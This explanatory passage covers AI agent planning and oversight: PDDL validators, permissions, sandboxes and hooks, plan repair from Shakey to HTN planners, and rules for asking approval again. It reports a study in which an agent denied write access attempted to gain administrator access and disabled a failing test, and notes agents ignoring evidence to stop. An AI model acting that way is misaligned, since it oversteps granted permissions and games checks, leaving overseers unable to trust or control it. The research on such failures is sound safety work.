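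A validator can also enforce limits on what happens during a plan. The validator in *SafeGen-LLM* (2026), a paper on robot planning, reports violations of safety constraints separately. If the user adds a constraint that every invoice must exist at all times, the validator will reject any plan that deletes one, even if the plan later restores it. If the translation is accurate, a concrete plan that passes these checks works and obeys the constraint.

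Translation into PDDL can make planning more reliable. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), GPT-5-mini solved an average of 92 percent of problems across four sets with a PDDL translation and 77 percent without one. Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97 percent either way. For a model this strong, the main benefit of a formal version may be that a program can check the plan.

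None of these checks shows that the translation is faithful, and HTN methods written by language models have the same problem. Suppose the model defines "old" as "unchanged for a year". The invoices then count as old, the planner deletes them, and the validator accepts the plan because it checks the plan only against the translation, not against the user's sentence. The constraint about invoices would prevent this only if the user had thought of it and the model had translated it correctly.

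*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that gives the model up to five rounds of feedback from a planner. The paper's tools check that the PDDL translation is well formed and that the problem has a solution. This catches many errors. But if a correct translation requires the tests to pass and they can't, the planner will find no solution, and its feedback could encourage the model to "repair" the translation by dropping the requirement.

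It is also hard to measure how often translations are unfaithful. Benchmark problems usually start from a correct formal version that researchers can compare a translation with, but a user's request has no such version. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues translated in the easier direction, from PDDL into English, and checked the results by hand, but they still could not rule out errors.

Users can at least check what the translation implies for their own case. Few people could judge a PDDL definition of "old", but many would notice an invoice in a list of the 212 files that the definition covers. They could also test whether the validator rejects a plan they know is unacceptable. These checks can reveal a bad translation but cannot prove that a translation is right.

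### Plans as code and enforced permissions

A model can also write its plan in a small programming language that contains only approved operations. *VeriPhy* (2026) uses this approach to check claims about videos. For each claim, the model writes a line of code, for example to count objects or test whether one event comes before another. A compiler checks the line before anything runs, and if the line is invalid, the system uses a more general check instead.

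This restores the closed list of expansions. Suppose the website's agent can use only three functions, one to delete the build folder's temporary files, one to run every test and one to update the staging server. If the functions work correctly, the agent cannot touch the invoices, however it interprets "old". But the compiler doesn't check whether a valid line is the right one, so it would accept a line that counts the wrong object in a video.

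The restriction works only if the agent has no other way to act. In Claude Code, users can add deny rules that block particular tools or commands. According to the documentation for Anthropic's developer kit, these rules apply to every call, even when the user has bypassed permission prompts. Telling the agent "don't push" in conversation is weaker, and writing the limit only in a plan is no safer. The classifier that decides whether to allow an action rereads the conversation each time, so Anthropic warns that a limit stated there can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. It recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

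A deny rule for one deletion command may not stop a program that deletes files in another way. A sandbox restricts both because it limits what any command can reach. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes how its coding agent Codex combines a sandbox with a separate policy on when the agent must ask for approval. On a user's own computer, the operating system enforces the sandbox, which typically limits the agent to the current project. Network access is off by default.

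Permissions and sandboxes give constraint guarantees that hold for every plan, whether or not anyone has read it. They don't guarantee that the approved plan can succeed, since a plan to deploy to another server will fail if the network is off. They are also too coarse to express a rule such as "deploy only if the tests have passed".

### Conditions checked before each step

A program can enforce that rule by checking a condition immediately before the step. Claude Code supports this through hooks, which are programs that run before an action and can deny it. A deployment hook could confirm that every test has passed on the exact version the agent is about to release. This gives the step a real precondition without anyone having to formalise the rest of the plan.

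Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recommend a similar gate for agents. In their experiment, an impossible action ended the run, whereas a gate would have returned an error message that the agent could respond to. They leave open whether agents would then recover. A gate ensures that its condition holds when the step begins, but it doesn't ensure that the agent can meet the condition. For example, the agent may clean up the files, find that the tests no longer pass, and stop halfway through the plan.

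Such limits can reduce the 64 sequences to 2. A sandbox that lets the agent change files only in the build folder leaves one way to clean up, which reduces the number to 16. A hook that requires every test to pass before deployment rules out both running only some of the tests and ignoring the two failures, which leaves 8. If the deployment tool can update only the staging server, 2 remain. In one, the agent runs the tests on a copy of the data. In the other, it runs them on the live customer database and fills it with false orders, because nobody restricted which database the tests may use.

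## When a step fails: repairing the plan or asking for approval again

An agent that stops because the tests fail stays within its limits but leaves the plan unfinished. It can retry the step, change the plan, or go back to the person who approved it. The right choice depends on why the step failed.

### Three kinds of failure

Robohub's *Integrated Task and Motion Planning (TAMP) in robotics* describes a household robot that plans to go from room A to room B, assuming the rooms are connected. The plan may fail because the hallway is too narrow, because the robot finds a good path but fails to follow it, or because the rooms are not connected.

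| What went wrong | Example | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| no refinement exists | the hallway is too narrow | a different abstract plan |
| execution departs from a refinement that works | a wheel slips and the robot hits the wall | trying again from the new position |
| the abstract plan rested on a false belief | the map shows an open door, but the door is locked | correcting the model and checking whether the plan still works |

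These failures can be hard to tell apart because the robot fails to arrive in each case. Many motion planners sample possible movements, so when they find no path, they cannot prove that none exists. The robot may also wrongly believe that the door is unlocked, and so not realize that its plan to go through that door has no refinement. A more abstract plan may still have one.

### How Shakey recovered

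STRIPS planned for a robot called Shakey, and a separate program, PLANEX1, carried out the plans. Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how it dealt with surprises. For each point in the plan, PLANEX1 works out a *kernel*, the set of facts that must hold there for the rest of the plan to succeed. The final kernel is the goal. The others follow by working backwards:

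kernel before step i = pre(i) ∪ (kernel after step i \ add(i))

In the example with one box, the robot goes from a to b, pushes the box from b to c, and returns to a. The kernels are:

| Facts in the kernel | What the robot does if they hold |
|---|---|
| robot at a, box at c | stop, because it has reached the goal |
| robot at c, box at c | goto(c, a) |
| robot at b, box at b | push(box, b, c) |
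| robot at a, box at b | goto(a, b) |

Before each step, PLANEX1 checks the kernels from the end of the plan backwards, which is top to bottom in the table. If someone has already moved the box to c, the robot at a has nothing to do. If a push fails and leaves the robot and the box at b, the robot pushes again. If the robot reaches c but leaves the box at b, no kernel holds, so PLANEX1 calls STRIPS to find a plan that reaches one of them, and here goto(c, b) is enough.

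Many facts belong to several kernels, so PLANEX1 arranges them in a triangular table to avoid testing any fact twice. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson call it a *triangle table* and also use it to store plans that STRIPS can reuse, whole or in part, as macro-operators.

Fikes traces how the system should handle a task where the robot must push three boxes together. The six-step plan is to push box B1 to B2, then fetch B3 from the next room and push it to B2. But the model is wrong in three ways: B1 is already next to B2, an unknown box stands in the robot's way, and the door to the next room is shut.

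1. The robot sets off for B1 and bumps into the unknown box. It takes a picture, adds the box to its model and repeats the step.
2. It finds nothing where it expected B1, and corrects B1's location. PLANEX1 now skips the first push, because B1 is already next to B2.
3. The robot finds the door shut. STRIPS produces a five-step detour that goes through another room, R3, to reach B3 and pushes B3 back the same way.
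4. PLANEX1 returns to the original plan and performs its last step, pushing B3 to B2.

The robot attempts nine actions instead of six and recovers without help. On the way, it takes a box through a room that was not part of the original plan. If the robot also knocked over a lamp there, PLANEX1 would not detect it, because the kernels contain only facts that the rest of the plan depends on.

### Acting before the details are settled

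Shakey had a complete plan before it moved. The planner in *Hierarchical Task and Motion Planning in the Now* (Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2011) instead commits to an abstract plan, works out only the first step in detail and carries it out. It then plans the next step from wherever the robot has ended up. Detailed plans for the distant future would mostly be wasted, because the robot cannot predict exactly how each action will turn out.

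In their example, the robot has to wash object A and put it in storage, and the abstract plan has just those two steps. Objects B and C are in the way, so the robot moves them aside, then puts A in the washer and runs it. It doesn't find out that object D blocks the path to storage until it plans the second step. It then puts A down, moves D, picks A up again and stores it.

The way the robot performs one step may make a later step impossible. The planner tries to choose steps that avoid this, but its guarantee of reaching the goal depends on *static connectivity*, which means that whatever the robot does, it can still reach every state it could reach at the start. If the problem is also finite and the model is correct, the planner will eventually reach any goal that was reachable at the start. It keeps adding detail until it plans with complete operators, and the goal is still reachable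 from whatever state the robot is in by then.

Vega-Brown and Roy describe this approach as making low-level decisions arbitrarily and trusting that they can be reversed. In the largest test, the robot cleaned six rooms and put stray objects in a closet. The task took 65 steps. The planner made 169 separate plans for it, none longer than seven steps, which kept each search small. The hierarchy gave little help when the task was to swap two blocks, whose moves interfere with each other. The proof also doesn't cover the robot's continuous space, where the implementation tries only a few possible paths and positions.

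Reversibility gives an existence guarantee even if the hierarchy lacks the downward refinement property. But the robot learns about D only after it has washed A, so a request for new approval would come mid-task. If the person refuses, the robot may be able to put everything back, but it cannot undo having entered a room. Reversibility in the model may also be misleading. If the model has no fact for "the vase is broken", a robot that drops the vase can appear able to return to the starting state.

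Other planners look for obstacles before the robot moves. *Combined Task and Motion Planning Through an Extensible Planner-Independent Interface Layer*, by Srivastava, Fang and colleagues, connects an ordinary task planner to an ordinary motion planner through a layer that reports obstacles to the task planner as new facts, as in the dishwasher example. These facts could also help an approver, because they explain why the plan has changed.

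### Repairing a plan made from methods

Designers of HTN planners must decide whether a repaired plan still has to be one that the methods could have generated. Zaidins, Goldman and colleagues (2025) prove in *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* that three recent algorithms use different definitions of plan repair.

Suppose the Toronto traveller has collected her poster and bought a bus ticket when the drivers go on strike. The algorithm Rewrite looks for a complete plan that the methods can generate and that begins with the actions she has already taken. It finds none, because no method combines a bus ticket with a taxi. The other two, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer, can retry the failed task "get to the airport", so she takes a taxi and wastes the ticket.

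The plan "collect poster, buy ticket, take taxi, fly" is not one of the three that the methods allow, so a program that checks logs against the methods would reject it, even though most travellers would prefer the taxi. Rewrite's repairs always pass that check, so they preserve the constraint guarantee. However, Rewrite doesn't try to keep the rest of the plan similar, while the other two try to change as little of it as possible.

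On satellite problems, IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer repaired every plan and Rewrite repaired between 60 and 85 percent. In one problem, an instrument lost its calibration before it could make an observation. The domain's methods always put an observation between two calibrations, so Rewrite found no repair, while IPyHOPPER and SHOPFixer calibrated the instrument again.

On problems with planetary rovers, Rewrite failed 99 times, IPyHOPPER 97 times and SHOPFixer 35 times. Most of IPyHOPPER's failures were timeouts, whereas Rewrite usually proved that no repair of the kind it looks for existed. In a manufacturing domain, Rewrite and SHOPFixer repaired every plan, but Zaidins and colleagues first had to add an action for resetting an order, because without it a disturbance could make recovery impossible.

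### Measuring how much a plan has changed

If people have already checked a plan, a repair that keeps most of it saves them work. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues, in *Plan stability*, argued in 2006 that planners should value this similarity between the old and new plans. Saetti and Scala (2025), in *Optimally stable plan repair*, use their measure, which counts the actions that appear in one plan but not the other:

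D(π, π′) = |π \ π′| + |π′ \ π|

The distance between two plans counts repeated actions separately and ignores their order. In one example, an agent crossing a grid meets an unexpected wall after its first move. The shortest new route takes six moves and has a distance of 11 from the original plan. Another route takes eight moves but is the more stable repair, because it soon rejoins the old path and has a distance of 7.

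Saetti and Scala turn repair into an ordinary planning problem in which each difference from the old plan adds a penalty of 1, so a planner that minimizes the total penalty finds the closest repair. In the Spider domain, repaired plans differed from the old ones by an average of 1.7 actions, compared with 29.3 when the same planner started from scratch.

Repair worked best after small disturbances. When one random action had changed the starting state, a simple optimal planner solved 75 of 106 problems by repair and 60 by replanning. After five random actions, it solved 53 by repair and 59 by replanning. Repair may not even keep the new plan close to the old one if the planner doesn't guarantee optimal plans. In one domain with very long plans, the planner Lama's repairs had an average distance of 1,028 from the old plan, compared with 683 when it ignored the old plan.

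A small distance doesn't mean the approver would accept the change. In Shakey's task with three boxes, the distance between the planned and attempted actions is only 5. One reason is that "push B3 into R1" has the same name whichever door the robot uses, so the measure treats the last part of the detour as unchanged. It also gives every action the same weight, whether the robot crosses an empty room or a nursery. Patrón and Birch, in *Plan proximity*, propose a different measure of stability, but any measure that compares only the text of two plans will miss effects that the text leaves out.

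### The same detour at different levels

An ABSTRIPS example shows how much the approved level matters. A robot had to bring two boxes together and finish in room RUNI. If DPDPCLK, a door on its route, is stuck, the robot can still reach the other side through rooms RRAM and RMYS.

| Plan the person approved | What the detour changes | Distance from the approved plan |
|---|---|---|
| two steps | nothing | 0 |
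| five steps | three door passages replace one | 4 |
| eleven steps | each new passage also needs a walk up to the door | 8 or more |

The rule "ask again if the approved plan changes" requires the robot to ask before making the detour if the person approved the five-step plan, but not if they approved the two-step plan. The robot's movements are the same in both cases.

This is consistent with what each person approved, since the two-step plan allows any route and the five-step plan specifies one. But it may not match what they care about. Someone who approved two steps might object strongly to a robot in RMYS, while someone who approved five might not mind which rooms it uses. The planner can also avoid more approval requests by showing people less detail.

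### When should the planner ask again?

Other rules depend on what the repair does. The table applies four possible triggers to Shakey's task with three boxes.

| Trigger | Requests during the task | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| the approved plan changes | 2 if the person approved all six steps, for the skipped push and the detour; 0 if they approved only "push the boxes together" | changes below the approved level |
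| an action would affect a fact the person named, such as "no box enters R3" | 1, before the detour | effects on facts that nobody named |
| an action is irreversible | 0, if the model is right that the robot can undo every move | unwelcome actions that the robot can undo |
| the total would exceed eight actions | 1, before the detour | harmful actions that cost little |

A rule that requires new approval for changes to the plan can interrupt the user often for little benefit. Nobody needs to approve skipping a push when the boxes are already together. The rule can also miss a serious change if the plan's wording stays the same. For example, *RunAgent* (2026) describes a system that carries out plans written in ordinary language. If a step keeps failing, the system substitutes a language model's answer to finish the plan. A step meant to calculate a figure may then end with a guess, even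 though the approved text hasn't changed.

Some evidence suggests that people don't want an agent to ask every time it goes beyond its instructions. In *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), three computer-science students judged the same actions with and without an explicit request for them. For instance, an agent might reschedule a meeting after the user asks it either to move the meeting or only to check for conflicts. Without the request, the share of votes for acting fell from 81 to 53 percent, but most of the students still favoured acting in 8 of 12 cases. Language models' rate of acting fell much more, by at least 78 percentage points. The sample of students was small, and nobody in the test had approved a detailed plan.

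Naming a fact is more precise, because the agent asks only when a step would affect that fact. How often it asks depends on the fact. "No box enters R3" would make it ask only on a detour, but "no file changes" would stop a coding agent at almost every step. The agent must also predict the effect before it acts. If its model doesn't show that a step takes a box through R3, the agent won't ask.

A rule that requires approval for irreversible actions usually interrupts the user less, but someone has to decide which actions count as irreversible. Pochampally contrasts moving a generated image to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, with deleting it permanently. Both carry out the instruction to clean up a folder, but only the permanent deletion triggers the rule. A reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it. For example, if an agent switches off a fire alarm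 for an hour, a fire during that hour could go undetected.

A cost limit catches an agent that keeps retrying a step that cannot work. Each retry may be harmless and change neither the plan nor any named fact. But a tight limit interrupts ordinary work, and a loose one allows a lot of waste. A cost limit also doesn't protect against a single command that deletes the invoices.

None of these rules directly covers an approval that rested on a false belief. Suppose a person approves deleting the old copy of a report because the agent told them there was a backup, but the backup turns out to be empty. The agent can still follow the plan exactly. Even a rule about irreversible actions might not stop it, because the person has already approved the deletion.

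*What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) offers a standard that does cover this case. An agent may act only if each assumption behind the action meets one of three conditions:

- the agent's own observations show that it is true
- the user has settled the question or explicitly authorised the action anyway
- the agent tells the user about the assumption while they can still undo the action

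An agent that learns the backup is empty would have to ask before deleting the report. If it could restore the report afterwards, it could delete it without asking and promptly tell the user. Applying the standard to every assumption could produce many questions, but agents can answer most of them by checking for themselves.

For most errands, it makes sense for the agent to ask before it takes an irreversible action or affects a named fact, and when an assumption the person relied on turns out to be false. A cost limit can stop endless retries. The agent can report other changes afterwards, as long as the person can still undo them.

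### Rules in use in 2026

In 2026, coding agents mostly tied approval to the kind of action. If Claude Code abandoned a step of an approved plan and found another way, it needed new approval only if its permission mode required approval for the new action anyway. Codex's approval policy also applied to individual actions.

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) gives the model more explicit rules for its tests. Under these rules, reaching a point of commitment is not by itself a reason to ask for approval. The model should ask only if the action carries a material risk, for example because it is destructive, costly, sensitive or hard to reverse outside the workspace. It should continue if the action is internal, reversible, free and well supported by current evidence. The rules do not list departing from an approved plan as a reason to ask.

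*HAS-Bench* (2026) also penalises unnecessary questions. A language model judges each request for authorisation and counts it as warranted if the action is high-stakes or irreversible, or if the user's intent is highly ambiguous. A request is unnecessary if the agent could have inferred the answer from what the user had already said, because it hands a routine decision back to the user.

### Do agents stop when a plan breaks?

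Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this with coding agents in *Knowing When to Stop*. They took 102 software repairs that an agent could normally complete and introduced one of twelve problems, which covered all three kinds of failure. Some agents had no permission to edit the code, so no allowed refinement existed. Others met a temporary fault that cleared on a second or third attempt. In other runs, the reported bug was already absent, so the task rested on a false belief.

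In one run, Gemini 3.5 Flash had to fix code in a folder that it could not change. By its fifth step, it had enough information to conclude that only someone with higher privileges could help. But it kept trying to write to the folder, attempted to gain administrator access, disabled the failing test and stopped only at the 80-step limit.

In 98.6 percent of the runs that needed outside help, across eight models, the agents collected enough evidence to show it, but in 33.5 percent they still continued until they ran out of steps. On average, the evidence was sufficient after seven or eight steps. Every unsafe action that Chen and colleagues detected came after the evidence was sufficient, which suggests that the agents had the information but did not treat it as a reason to stop.

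Giving the agents a tool for requesting human help, with instructions on when to use it, reduced the share that ran out of steps from 34.0 to 6.7 percent. The share that tried something unsafe after seeing the evidence fell from 3.89 to 0.68 percent. Agents with the tool also made a few requests for help with problems that would have cleared up by themselves. One model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, rarely used the tool. Adding a separate program that watched for signs of a blockage and prompted a review raised its success rate from 7.6 to 21.8 percent after the environment was working again.

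Models also ask for approval less often when doing the work than when judging someone else's proposal. Pochampally found this in all ten models tested, and for one the rate of asking fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent. An agent's answer to "would you ask first?" is therefore weak evidence of what it will do when a plan fails. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues found that planning agents changed the state of the world far more often than they inspected it, which makes false beliefs harder to discover.

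A check just before a commitment can help, but only if the agent can see the relevant fact at that point. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites by replaying their work up to the final confirmation and then asking them whether to submit or stop. This reduced harmful confirmations by 5 to 12 percentage points and legitimate ones by less than 3. When the warning was on the page under review, as part of the site's own record, harmful confirmations fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the warning several steps earlier in an email, the question made almost no difference. A check on an approved plan should therefore restate the person's limits and any changed assumptions, since the agent may no longer take them into account.

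The person who receives a request also needs enough information to answer it. In the tests of coding agents, requests for help almost always named the obstacle, but 35.7 percent only partly described what the agent had done and checked. If Shakey reported only that the door was shut, the person would not know that two of the three boxes were already together, or that the proposed detour would take the third through R3.
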